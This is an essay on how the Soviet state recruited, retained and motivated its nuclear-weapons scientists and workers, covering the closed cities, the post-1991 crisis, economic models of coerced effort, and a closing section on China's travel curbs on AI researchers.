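The KGB linked Landau's withdrawal to his wish to travel abroad, which was harder for people with secret jobs. If that was his plan, it had not worked by the time of the report. In February 1957 he and his co-author Evgeny Lifshitz assumed the authorities would not let them go to a conference in England. In May he gave a visiting American physicist a list of Soviet scientists to invite, including himself, and, according to the KGB, mentioned that he and Tamm had done calculations for the bombs.

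### What the authorities could see

Kapitsa refused openly. He put his objections in writing, signed them and asked Stalin to pass them to Beria. The state knew exactly what he would not do, and it could punish him by taking away what it had given him. The punishment also harmed the state, because one of its best experimental physicists spent seven years working with makeshift equipment.

The police knew what Landau said but could not tell how hard he was working. An informer could report that he wanted to do as little as possible, but only another theorist could judge how much he could have done, and few were at his level. Tikhonov's group should have served as a check, but it understood the problem less well than Landau's group did. Pavlov had to ask Keldysh which group was right, so he could not have noticed if Landau had failed to come up with an idea.

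A missing document was much easier to notice than held-back effort. The data for the hydrogen bomb calculations reached Landau's group on a single handwritten sheet of graph paper, which later disappeared at the institute where Tikhonov's group worked. Someone may have destroyed it with the rough drafts and failed to record this. A senior security official came from the ministry on a Saturday and spent nearly an hour with the institute's head of security. On Monday the head of security arrived 15 minutes early and shot himself before his colleagues came in. Landau had told a friend that January that he was far from working for the good of the motherland, but he received the state's highest civilian title after the bomb went off.

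## The closed cities after Stalin

Landau could withdraw from secret work in 1955 partly because Stalin and Beria were dead. People in the closed cities also had less to fear by then, though they still needed permission to leave. The state now relied more on housing, food and safety to keep them. In the 1990s it often failed to pay their wages. Many young specialists left, but older staff tended to stay. There is little evidence that people from the nuclear cities went to build weapons for other countries.

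### Life inside the fence

The rules eased gradually after Stalin's death, and some people, including Tamm, Valsky and Altshuler, moved away for good. Outsiders still needed an official invitation to enter. Russian Life's article *Sarov* (2020) quotes a long-time resident, the actor Roman Svanidze, on a mathematics teacher who almost divorced her husband because he had vanished. He was in Sarov and could not write to her. Officials later relaxed the rules enough for him to tell her where he was, and she joined him. When Svanidze went away to study, he had to say he came from Arzamas or Nizhny Novgorod.

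Living standards rose faster than freedom of movement. Under Khrushchev, architects designed new flats, shops and cinemas for Chelyabinsk-40. Residents worked a five-day week and took holidays at resorts reserved for nuclear workers. At one point they owned two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which draws on Brown's research. They also lived longer than the national average, but doctors had turned away unhealthy recruits and the city had better medical care than most, so their longer lives do not show that the plant was safe.

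The state went on assigning graduates to the nuclear sites. Each year the sites sent the education ministry a list of the specialists they wanted, and the ministry filled it with the best graduates of universities in Moscow, Leningrad and the regions. Bukharin (1999) writes in *Stewards and Custodians*, an article on the nuclear workforce, that these graduates had to work at the sites for at least several years. Many evidently stayed much longer, since the people who joined during the expansion of the 1960s and 1970s were only reaching retirement age when he wrote. In their introduction to a 2001 Carnegie Endowment report on the nuclear and missile cities, Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal write that free housing, higher pay and better shops attracted the top graduates. Specialists who moved away had to give up these benefits, which made leaving expensive.

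### A second weapons institute

On 26 March 1954 the Council of Ministers decided that KB-11 needed a duplicate and told the Ministry of Medium Machine Building to propose an institute and a site. The result was Chelyabinsk-70, a new closed city in the Urals now called Snezhinsk. The project had often given one task to two groups, and it now had two complete institutes designing bombs.

Kirill Shchelkin, Khariton's deputy at Sarov, had pushed for the new institute and became its first scientific head and chief designer. Vodolaga, Voloshin and Kuznetsov (2020) tell his story in an admiring book that the institute helped to publish. After Shchelkin defended his doctoral thesis in November 1946, Vavilov offered him the post of deputy director at the institute Kapitsa had just lost. Shchelkin declined because he wanted to do research. Two months later he was appointed to KB-11, where his first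 job was to find staff and equipment. Shchelkin's son wrote that Kurchatov had invited his father, so the appointment may not have been an order.

Shchelkin seems to have become committed to the work, whatever he felt about the transfer. By the end of 1953 he had been made a Hero of Socialist Labour three times, but *Pravda* first printed his name and photograph after he died in 1968, aged 57. The book quotes him as saying that he did not regret losing his health, because he had been useful to his country.

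By 1998 Chelyabinsk-70's institute employed about 11,000 people and Sarov's employed 18,000 to 20,000. Russia could no longer pay these large workforces regularly.

### When the money ran out

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Nuclear specialists went months without pay, and the closed cities lost most of their privileges. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that staff in several of the cities went on strike. On 30 October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the Chelyabinsk-70 institute, shot himself in his office. Press reports linked his death to the institute's debts and unpaid wages.

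The crisis changed who worked on the bombs. Bukharin gives the ages of researchers at the two institutes:

| Age | Sarov, 1985 | Sarov, 1994 | Chelyabinsk-70, 1985 | Chelyabinsk-70, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| 30 to 50 | 69.5% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 44.0% |
| Over 50 | 20.1% | 34.5% | 29.3% | 54.7% |

The difference between the institutes is doubtful, because some Russian experts told an American–Russian meeting in 1998 that Sarov had the older staff. But the table shows that young researchers almost disappeared from both, and institute directors complained of this too. Specialists who had started in the late 1970s and 1980s were leaving for commercial jobs, probably in local banks, services and factories. Avangard, Sarov's warhead assembly plant, lost about 30 per cent of its workforce in several years.

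In 1998 the government planned to cut the number of defence workers in the closed cities from about 75,000 to 40,000 by 2005, but it was losing the people it most needed to keep. About a fifth of the Sarov institute's staff were past retirement age and kept working because pensions were small and irregular. Managers avoided replacing them with younger people. The nuclear unions said at a meeting that taking jobs away from pensioners, especially in the closed cities, "would be a crime". The older staff may have been loyal to the work, but they also had few other ways to earn a living.

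Recruitment had depended on the state's power to assign graduates, which had collapsed by the early 1990s. None of the secondary-school pupils polled in Chelyabinsk-70 saw a future inside the city. The institutes turned to their own colleges for recruits. In 1991, Sarov's college opened a department where the institute's scientists taught. About 180 young specialists joined the institute in 1998.

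The atomic ministry also persuaded the government to exempt graduates from military service if they went straight into a full-time job at one of its sites. This was a milder version of the old method of making a job attractive by making the alternative unpleasant. The exemption did not help the weapons institutes compete with civilian nuclear power stations, which could offer it too. The ministry planned to pay very high salaries to an elite of about 3,000 managers, scientists and designers, much as Stalin had proposed to Kurchatov in 1946.

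Bukharin warned that the Chelyabinsk-70 institute would practically cease to exist by about 2015 unless it hired new staff. It is still operating, so it must have done so.

### Wanting to leave and leaving

The Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov could survey cities that were closed to Western researchers. For *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov, 2001), he questioned specialists in five nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and at three missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev.

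In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of respondents earned less than 50 dollars a month. Fifty dollars bought more in Russia than in the West, but 58 per cent had taken second jobs to get by, and 89 per cent said their living conditions had worsened since 1992. Even so, only 14 per cent wanted to work outside Russia. Six per cent were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent said it did not matter where he went, because "the main thing is that I should be paid money".

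The missile specialists were more willing to go abroad than the nuclear specialists, although fewer of them reported a decline in their living conditions (67 per cent) or had a second job (28 per cent). A quarter wanted to emigrate, and 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military industry. The missile cities were mostly open and less isolated, so their residents may have found it easier to imagine living elsewhere. People in the nuclear cities, where the security services were still powerful, may also have been more careful about what they told a sociologist.

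Far fewer people seem to have gone abroad than said they wanted to. Konstantinova (2023), in *Emigration from closed administrative-territorial formations of the nuclear industry in the 1990s*, finds that emigration from the nuclear cities was fairly limited, peaked in 1996 and then declined. Most of the emigrants were under 40. Some left because they could not make full use of their scientific abilities, so pay was not the only reason. In *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), Pikayev told the newspaper Dawn that many scientists had left the closed cities but had fortunately gone to the West.

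The West most feared that weapons specialists would go to states trying to build a bomb. Pikayev and Wolfsthal knew of only one attempt by a large group to do so. In 1992 the authorities took a group of missile experts from Miass off a plane at a Moscow airport just before it left for Pyongyang. Its representatives had apparently already visited North Korea to look at working conditions. Individuals may have gone unnoticed, and an expert could also sell information by telephone, fax or computer without leaving home. But the National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) also reports that few weapons specialists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories.

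### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

Western governments tried to give the scientists a reason to stay in Russia and take up civilian work. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored an American law that financed the dismantling of Soviet weapons, and its supporters also wanted it to fund civilian jobs for former weapons scientists. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow matched these scientists with Western grants. About 7,000 leading experts from across the nuclear complex took part in its projects in 1998. Most were senior researchers, though the people leaving were mainly young, and engineers and factory workers received little support.

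The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the US Department of Energy and the Russian atomic ministry started in 1998, was supposed to create 30,000 to 50,000 commercial jobs within five to seven years. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US government's auditors at GAO, found that the initiative had spent about 15.9 million dollars by the end of 2000, about 70 per cent of it in the United States. Its 26 projects employed 370 people, mainly part-time. The auditors had earlier found that some scientists paid under a similar American programme were still working part-time on weapons.

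To test whether such grants worked, the political scientist Deborah Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. They published the results in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). Ball had described the survey in a lecture the year before, which the Wilson Center summarised in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* About 21 per cent of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Older people, women and those living in or near Moscow were less likely to say so, while experience of weapons research made no difference.

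Twelve per cent of scientists who had received Western grants would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work". This is plausible, but the grants were not awarded at random, and the winners may have been more successful scientists who already had better prospects at home. Half the sample had received grants, which implies an overall share of 18.5 per cent rather than 21, so the figures must come from slightly different calculations. The American government, which was helping to pay for the grants, also paid for the survey.

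The results provide little direct evidence about Sarov or Chelyabinsk-70, because the atomic ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The scientists they reached had worked in fields potentially relevant to weapons. Most of these scientists approved of restrictions on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, which makes it harder to assume that everyone subject to such rules resented them.

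### Residents who wanted the fence

When the government asked the residents of Ozersk, the former Chelyabinsk-40, in 1989 and 1999 whether to open their city, they voted both times to keep it closed. According to the museum, which takes this from Brown, half of the nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if it opened.

Special supplies might explain the first vote but hardly the second, which came after years of unpaid wages. Safety probably mattered more. A former resident called Konstantin recalled that as a child he thought of a "city" as a protected place that swindlers, beggars and former prisoners could not enter. When he was six, on a family trip to another town, he was shocked to see someone begging in the street for the first time. Another resident was proud that the state trusted people like her enough to let them live there. The polls also left out people who had disliked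 living behind a fence and had already moved away. Still, residents now feared losing what the barrier protected, though in 1953 it had stopped Valsky's classmate from going to his own wedding.

The fence has also helped some businesses and hurt others. Dmitry Chorich, who supplies restaurants in Sarov, told Russian Life that it protected him from competitors and let him raise his prices. Roman Aleinik, who owns a bookshop there, had to pay for deliveries twice because his supplier's lorry could not pass the checkpoint and he needed to hire a local one to meet it.

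### Did the science cities last?

*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) studies what became of the towns where the Soviet Union concentrated its research. In a summary for the economics network CEPR, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia count 95 of these science cities in what is now Russia. They compared each one with places that were similar when the state founded or developed it. This is a fairer test than comparing them with the rest of Russia, because the government often chose their locations for military reasons that had little to do with whether a town would otherwise prosper.

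The science cities are now more innovative and productive than the matched places. They have more highly skilled workers and pay them better. The gap survived the huge cuts in research funding after 1991, and the economists rule out differences in public spending as its cause. They attribute the gap to persistence (skilled people and their institutions stayed where they were) and to agglomeration, the advantage that skilled people and firms gain from being near one another.

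Only some of these 95 cities were closed. The list almost certainly includes the ten closed nuclear cities, since they were research and production centres: Sarov, Snezhinsk, Ozersk, Lesnoy, Novouralsk, Zarechny, Trekhgorny, Seversk, Zheleznogorsk and Zelenogorsk. In 2001 the Russian government acknowledged 42 closed cities of every kind, including military bases, so more than half of the 95 must have been open by then. The average result therefore shows the lasting effect of gathering scientists in one place, but does not isolate any effect of fencing them in. It also excludes what other Russian towns lost when the state sent their best graduates away.

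### Sarov today

Sarov is still a closed city in December 2026, and its institute still designs and tests nuclear weapons. Residents are less cut off than they once were. All can travel within Russia, and those without access to secrets can go on holiday abroad. But in 2020 the institute's staff could not go abroad, take telephones or recording devices to work, or tell their families what they were working on. Close relatives had to apply to the FSB, the domestic security service, three months before visiting a resident. The FSB let the photographer Vladimir Cherkasov's daughter in but refused her husband and son.

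The institute recruits mainly from the town's college, which looks for students in nearby towns and villages. Ilya Farin came from Ardatov, in the same region, because the college was prestigious, close to home and likely to lead to a research job. Living behind barbed wire felt odd at first, but six years later he no longer noticed it, and the restrictions on his job did not worry him. Someone more bothered by such conditions would probably not have applied. Local recruiting gives the institute people who are used to the rules, but Bukharin feared that the weapons centres would stagnate intellectually without scientists from the leading universities.

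The work is still dangerous. Five Sarov scientists died in August 2019 in an accident at a naval test range, and thousands of people gathered in the main square to see their coffins. On 4 December 2026 the institute announced "serious consequences" from an accident during scheduled work, according to Meduza's *Nuclear center in Sarov, in Russia’s Nizhny Novgorod region, reports an incident* (2026). The accident killed five people, according to CBS News' *Unexplained incident at Russia nuclear facility causes fire, kills 5 people* (2026). The Ukrainian news site DSnews reported that the official cause was a powder charge that had gone off by itself.

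The staff have fewer chances to work with foreigners than they had in the 1990s, when Sarov's scientists met regularly with colleagues from Los Alamos and the two became sister cities. The United States, the European Union and several other countries sanctioned the institute after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The state has also been prosecuting scientists elsewhere in Russia. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered the detention of a space researcher accused of treason, which The Moscow Times described as the latest in a string of such cases. These cases gave anyone in Sarov with foreign contacts reason to be careful.

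## What held people and what made them work: the cases compared

The Soviet state could use fences and transfer orders to keep physicists at atomic sites, and it kept nearly everyone it badly wanted. Getting people to think hard about their work was more difficult, because neither measure could force them to do it. Their effort depended largely on whether anyone could tell that they were trying.

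| Group | How the state recruited them | What kept them | How others checked their work | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists | Persuasion, then orders | The fence, privileges, interest, belief in the bomb | Tests and colleagues' judgement | Atomic and hydrogen bombs |
| Senior managers | Orders | A ruined career if they left | Deadlines, quantity, purity | Working plants, sometimes late |
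| Graduates and plant operators | Compulsory job assignments | The fence, housing, pay | Written procedures, measured output | Plutonium and enriched uranium |
| Prisoners | Transfers from other camps | Guards | Work quotas | Mines, roads, foundations |
| German specialists | Removal, contracts, prisoner-of-war camps | Guards, and the secrets they knew | Measured samples, rival Soviet groups | Uranium metal, filters, a centrifuge; some failures |
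| Imprisoned Soviet scientists | Arrest | Their sentences | Loosely, except on urgent problems | Ways to separate radioactive waste; part of the theory of diffusion plants |
| Reluctant theorists such as Landau | Orders to their institutes | The protection that secret work gave | A rival group, then the test | Calculations for the bombs |

The most productive people included Khariton, who joined willingly, and Riehl, who was a captive. As among the German groups, clear tasks, good information and powerful backing seem to have mattered more to the results than how people were recruited.

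### Staying and trying

Economists treat staying in a job and working hard at it as separate decisions. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can use force as well as pay. The employer first invests in force ("guns" in the model, a term that also covers guards, confiscated papers and courts that favor the employer). He then offers a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.

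A worker who refuses would normally get her outside option, written ū. The employer's force, g, reduces this to ū − g, because he can hurt her before she gets away. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, a, which is also the probability that the work succeeds. Two conditions then have to hold:

- **She stays** if her expected wage, minus expected punishment and the cost of her effort, is at least ū − g.
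- **She tries** up to the point where the difference between her payoff from success and her payoff from failure equals the cost to her of a little more effort.

In the model, force directly affects only whether a worker stays. It raises effort indirectly, because a worker with nowhere better to go will accept lower wages and harsher punishments, which makes it cheaper for the employer to demand effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that force and effort rise together, and that force always leaves the worker worse off, with her loss exceeding the employer's gain.

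The Soviet state could easily reduce people's alternatives, as it did Gladyshev's, because it controlled almost every employer, most urban housing and the border. A physicist who left one state institute could only go to another. Coercing able people is harder where they can escape. Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, argues that rebel groups can only trick or threaten the less able into fighting, because able people have good alternatives and run away if coerced.

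The model also helps explain why the closed cities paid so well. Even an employer who coerces workers has to reward success to get it, so coerced workers can earn as much as free ones. Litvinov's high pay at KB-11 is therefore poor evidence that people there were free to leave.

The model explains less clearly why recruiters tried to persuade leading scientists but gave managers orders, even though both depended on the same state. The likely reason is that a ministry could see whether a manager had delivered his graphite but could not easily tell whether a theorist was doing his best.

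### What it takes to make slacking a bad bet

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that working hard leaves a scientist 10 units worse off, measured in whatever he values. If he slacks, his managers find out with probability p. He receives R if they find nothing wrong and P if they catch him. We assume for now that they never blame him by mistake.

Working hard gives him R − 10, and slacking gives him (1 − p)R + pP on average. He will work if

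R − 10 ≥ (1 − p)R + pP, which simplifies to R − P ≥ 10/p.

The gap between reward and punishment must therefore be at least 12.5 if managers detect slacking 80 per cent of the time, and 100 if they detect it only 10 per cent of the time.

An ordinary employer can do little more than dismiss a scientist caught slacking. If the scientist could get 20 units elsewhere, the employer has to pay him at least 32.5 to keep him working when detection is good and 120 when it is poor. A state that can punish him harshly enough to leave him with minus 70 units if caught needs to pay only 30 even when detection is poor, which is the wage he would want for doing the job voluntarily. Threats therefore save the most money where effort is hardest to see, which makes them tempting in research.

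But research often fails even when people work hard. If managers also blame a hard-working scientist with probability q, the necessary gap becomes 10/(p − q). With p at 0.1 and q at 0.05, the gap doubles to 200. If managers blame hard-working scientists as often as idle ones, no punishment is severe enough, because working hard doesn't reduce the chance of being punished.

Beria took this risk when he threatened the managers of the gaseous diffusion plant over a fault they could not explain. Fear could also make people choose badly, as Pavlov did with lithium deuteride.

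Much of the everyday punishment was for things that managers could easily see. Artemov writes that people who left their jobs without permission, missed work or were repeatedly late could be sentenced to corrective labour or even prison. Workers who broke technical rules could be sent to a camp, and managers sometimes brought them back to the site afterwards as a warning. At KB-11, which chose its staff with special care, 378 people, or one employee in ten, were penalised in nine months of 1950, and 86 of them went to court.

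Such penalties could get people to their desks on time and make them follow procedures. But Artemov distinguishes discipline from productivity. He says that even ordinary workers in a high-technology plant needed some initiative, which a strict hierarchy tended to discourage. Managers also hid spare capacity and asked for more than they needed, which he thinks even the closest supervision could not stop.

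### What people chose to learn

In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky let workers invest in skills before the employer decides how much force to use. Coerced workers have a reason to avoid skills that make them more valuable to their current employer, because he will use more force on them. They do better to learn skills that would help them elsewhere.

Von Ardenne followed this logic when he steered his institute away from building the bomb. Sakharov's career shows the same danger, since his idea for the hydrogen bomb led to his transfer to Sarov. But many young researchers at KB-11 became experts in a subject that was useless anywhere else. The state gave them quick promotion, good colleagues and interesting problems, and few of them could have left anyway.

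Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this result to explain why coercion is common in hard physical work and rare in work that needs care or special skill. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea had explained the same pattern by arguing that, for psychological reasons, it is hard to make people careful by punishing them. The prisoners' poor results in complex construction fit both explanations. They also fit a simpler one, that many of the prisoners had never learned a building trade.

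### A design already known to work

The Soviet leadership could judge its scientists unusually well on the first atomic bomb because spies had told it what the British and Americans were doing. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's research, credits the spy Klaus Fuchs with the key information on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives.

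The leadership did not trust this material at first. Britain's MAUD report, which found that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap. A former KGB officer quoted in The Independent recalled that Beria warned an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

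Using the reports required physicists who could tell whether they were right. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) explains that Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated before the German invasion that a bomb needed about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, while the MAUD report gave 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. Both calculations grew out of a paper published by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, which makes their agreement less impressive. But when Kurchatov read the report in late 1942, he could see that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought.

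Artemov writes that intelligence helped the Special Committee judge which tasks were achievable, and so set realistic targets. It also made excuses less convincing. When the graphite factory decided the required purity was unachievable, the committee had good reason to doubt it, because the Americans were already running graphite reactors.

The hydrogen bomb was harder to supervise. The "pipe" design, which came partly from American intelligence, could not work, so a manager who judged Zeldovich's group against it would have blamed capable people for failing at something impossible. Sakharov's layered bomb had no foreign model that managers could check the work against.

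Much of the project's output was also easy to measure. Chemists could test the purity of uranium, and a test explosion showed whether a bomb worked. But after a failure, somebody still had to find out whether the cause was laziness, bad luck or a problem with the physics.

### Two factories, one machine

Giving the same job to two organisations meant that if one succeeded, the other could hardly claim that the task was impossible. Artemov adds that duplication raised the chance that at least one team would succeed, and let managers compare results before deciding what to do next.

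His best example is the machines for the gaseous diffusion plant. The First Chief Directorate ordered them from an artillery factory in Gorky, which was used to long production runs, and from the Kirov works in Leningrad, which made small batches of specialised equipment. Nobody knew which kind of experience would matter more.

By the end of 1946 the Gorky and Kirov factories had each built 20 machines to their own designs. Gorky's were clearly better in trials, so the directorate used only those in the first section of the plant. Kirov then replaced the heads of its design departments and rebuilt its workshops. Its machines won the next trials, and the directorate used only those in the second section. Gorky's director, who was also its chief designer, lost both posts. The armaments ministry then re-equipped his factory, which soon produced improved machines of its own. Between 1946 and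 1952 the two factories developed over 40 designs, of which nine from Kirov and eight from Gorky went into production.

The economist Mancur Olson argued that this kind of competition between state organisations worked only for uniform goods that were easy to measure, and failed in high technology. Artemov regards the atomic project as a counterexample. The diffusion machines are only a partial counterexample, because although they were complicated to design, they were fairly easy to compare once built. Olson may still have been right about work whose quality is hard to measure.

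Winning a trial did not guarantee success either. The first section of the plant, which used Gorky's winning machines, failed to enrich uranium properly in 1949. The trials had shown which machine was better, but not whether thousands of them would work together.

Rivalry was also expensive. The government built a third plant, which enriched uranium with magnets, at roughly the same estimated cost as the diffusion and plutonium plants. Its first section opened at the end of 1950 but was much less efficient than the diffusion plant, so the government closed it and gave the buildings to a factory that assembled bombs. Building it was a reasonable precaution when nobody knew which method would work best. Rivals could also withhold help. The Germans said Vekshinsky had done this with von Ardenne's magnet.

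The project's leaders evidently thought the benefits were worth it. Officially, the government founded the second weapons institute, in the Urals, so that bomb design could continue if war destroyed the first, KB-11. The designers believed the new institute's main purpose was to keep KB-11, "the old cat", from dozing off.

### Patriotism, curiosity, rewards or terror?

Historians agree on most of the facts but give different weight to the causes of the project's success. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway stresses the country's strong prewar community of physicists and Stalin's decision to put the bomb first despite the devastation of the war. He thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the stolen information, though more slowly. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, similarly objects to Russian publications that present KGB spies, rather than scientists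 and engineers, as the fathers of the bomb.

Artemov pays more attention to management. He argues that the command economy worked unusually well here because the government gave the project unlimited priority and combined this with rivalry, harsh pressure and large rewards. Kozhevnikov's study of Kapitsa suggests that leading scientists also wanted power over how the state used science, and that they were bargaining with the government as well as obeying it.

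Artemov and Holloway also describe the participants' motives differently. Artemov writes that the great majority believed they were saving Soviet cities from the fate of Hiroshima, and so felt no moral discomfort. He is probably right about the belief, which appears in many memoirs, but Landau and perhaps Sakharov did feel some discomfort. Holloway takes the scientists' fear of punishment seriously. He also argued, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, that the weapon "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy" for physics. Physicists could therefore fear the state and still value the project as a refuge from it.

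Terror eased after Stalin's death, so the years that followed help show how much the project had depended on it. Some of the best-known scientists left, yet in November 1955 KB-11's designers successfully tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful kind of weapon than Sakharov's layered device. By Artemov's figures, the country had 120 nuclear warheads in 1953, 150 in 1954 and 660 in 1957.

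The warheads are weaker evidence than the two-stage bomb, because many came from plants that the government had built or planned under Stalin, while the bomb required new ideas. Terror was evidently not necessary for original work once the teams and laboratories existed. We can infer little from this about whether the state could have assembled them so quickly without terror, and nothing about whether the fences were necessary, because they stayed up.

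The United States built its bomb without a Gulag, and Britain opened a gaseous diffusion plant in 1956. Artemov reports estimates that the American programme of 1941–50 and the Soviet one of 1945–53 cost about the same and had comparable results, which he takes as a sign that the Soviet project used its money efficiently. But the Soviet designers had American results to copy, and the rouble figures probably understate the true cost because the state set the prices in its own accounts and paid prisoners little.

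The argument is easier to settle group by group. Fear of an American attack and interest in the physics are the most convincing explanations for the leading designers, though rewards and protection also contributed. Operators cared more about pay and housing, and the fence kept in those who would have left. Prisoners stayed and worked almost entirely because they were forced to. The case that terror worked is strongest for managers and suppliers, who were used to missing deadlines and could often do better if they tried. Even for them, the effect of a threat is hard to separate from that of the extra equipment and specialists that usually came with it.

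### What secrecy cost

Secrecy helped hold people in place, but it also took up their time. The economic historian Mark Harrison has tried to measure that lost time from Soviet archives. His *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017) describes a system in which officials tracked every secret document from its creation to its destruction or transfer to an archive. The inventories and receipts were secret too, so officials had to track those as well.

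At least a third of the files from 1954 to 1982 in the Soviet Lithuanian KGB's archive came from this tracking. Harrison estimates that the burden was about ten times that of American secrecy in 2010. He warns that a security service's files may not be typical of other offices, and that the share of files may not match the share of working time. The atomic project, where even typists were suspect, could easily have had a comparable burden, but nobody has measured it.

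A law of June 1947 imposed severe penalties for carelessly revealing secrets, and it disrupted the labour camps run by the ministry that was also building the atomic sites. The existence of a camp was a secret, so its commandant could not legally order supplies, arrange rail deliveries or use the camp's bank account. Frightened officials wrote to their superiors to share responsibility for the problem, and the superiors set up working groups. None of the proposed solutions took effect, but people found ways around the law, and work slowed but did not stop.

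The secrecy rules could be hard to find out. In March 1948 the government issued instructions for handling both "secret" and "top secret" papers, but classified the instructions as top secret. Officials cleared only for secret papers therefore could not read the instructions, even though they might go to prison for breaking them.

Vetting could also exclude loyal people. In 1972 the KGB in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior posts despite compromising information about them. Of the 128 items against them, only three concerned suspicious behaviour at the time. Almost all the rest were about their relatives, their origins or things they had done at least twenty years before. Harrison points out that such evidence is a poor guide to loyalty, so the KGB must have rejected loyal people and approved disloyal ones. The list dates from a generation after the first Soviet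 bomb, but the atomic project had relied on the same kind of evidence when it turned away students with convicted relatives.

Secrecy also made effort harder to check. Harrison found that arms manufacturers in the 1930s used secrecy to hide their costs from the defence ministry, although the law tied prices to those costs. The Special Committee had its own informants at the atomic sites, so it was harder to fool. But compartmentalisation still kept useful critics away from the work, as Lev Altshuler found when he questioned the design of the first bomb.

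Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, describes the offices that grew up around Soviet secrecy as a "parasitic bureaucracy" with no other reason to exist. Harrison takes a more mixed view in *Secret Leviathan*, arguing that secrecy first helped the Communist leaders keep power and build a capable state, but that beyond a certain point more secrecy protected them while weakening the state's ability to act.

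### Why the rest of the economy could not copy it

The atomic project got supplies, offices and housing quickly because it had priority over everyone else. Its supply orders were marked with a diagonal red stripe, and factory managers knew the consequences of failing to fill one. When the First Chief Directorate needed offices and staff housing in crowded post-war Moscow, the Special Committee gave three senior officials 24 hours to arrange them, and they met the deadline.

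A red stripe gives an order priority only if most orders don't have one. Artemov argues that the government could use these methods for a few breakthroughs, but that the economy could not have supported many more such "special zones". The atomic project took about 3 per cent of the country's capital investment in 1946–50 and about 4 per cent in the following five years, excluding what other ministries spent to supply it. This share was modest, but the project also took some of the scarcest equipment and many of the best people. Other industries had to train replacements for the engineers they lost, and they could not all have filled their posts by taking engineers from one another.

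The government soon ran into this limit. In the early 1950s it also put rockets and military electronics under the Special Committee. It considered both urgent, but only partly applied the atomic project's methods to them.

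## China's travel controls on AI researchers

China restricts foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers, the closest present-day counterpart to the Soviet rules that kept weapon designers at home. The controls began in 2025, when officials warned AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States and one company's staff began handing in their passports. Since September 2026, a national regulation has allowed ministries to stop people from leaving if they break technology export rules. But these researchers live in ordinary cities, many work for private companies, and reports of the controls do not describe the state assigning anyone to a job.

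### The first warnings and held passports

Senior officials and state-company executives with access to confidential information have long faced curbs on private travel, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). In early 2025 the controls reached DeepSeek, a private AI laboratory in Hangzhou. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January and surprised foreign competitors with how little computing power the model seemed to need.

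DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports in March, according to The Next Web's 2026 article *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The article dates this to "earlier this year" but also to shortly after R1's release, so it must mean March 2025. The usual justification for holding researchers' passports was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets.

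At about the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were warning top AI entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States. According to The Next Web's summary, officials feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, or that the United States would detain executives for diplomatic leverage. The summary does not give the number of sources behind either report.

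An entrepreneur could ignore a warning, but an employee without a passport cannot board an international flight, even if the law allows the trip. Holding researchers' passports also makes it harder for them to resign and join American laboratories, although this was not among the reported fears.

### The Manus founders

The best-documented case involves two founders of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Manus began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus, in a deal worth at least two billion dollars. Meta also said Manus would close its Chinese operations, according to Fortune (2026).

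In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China during the review, though they could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

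All of this comes from the Financial Times. The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* attributes the summons to three of the newspaper's sources and the travel ban to two of them. The Chinese government did not confirm the ban. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). Meta said the purchase complied fully with the law. In April the Chinese government told Meta to undo the purchase, which shows that the review was serious but does not confirm the ban.

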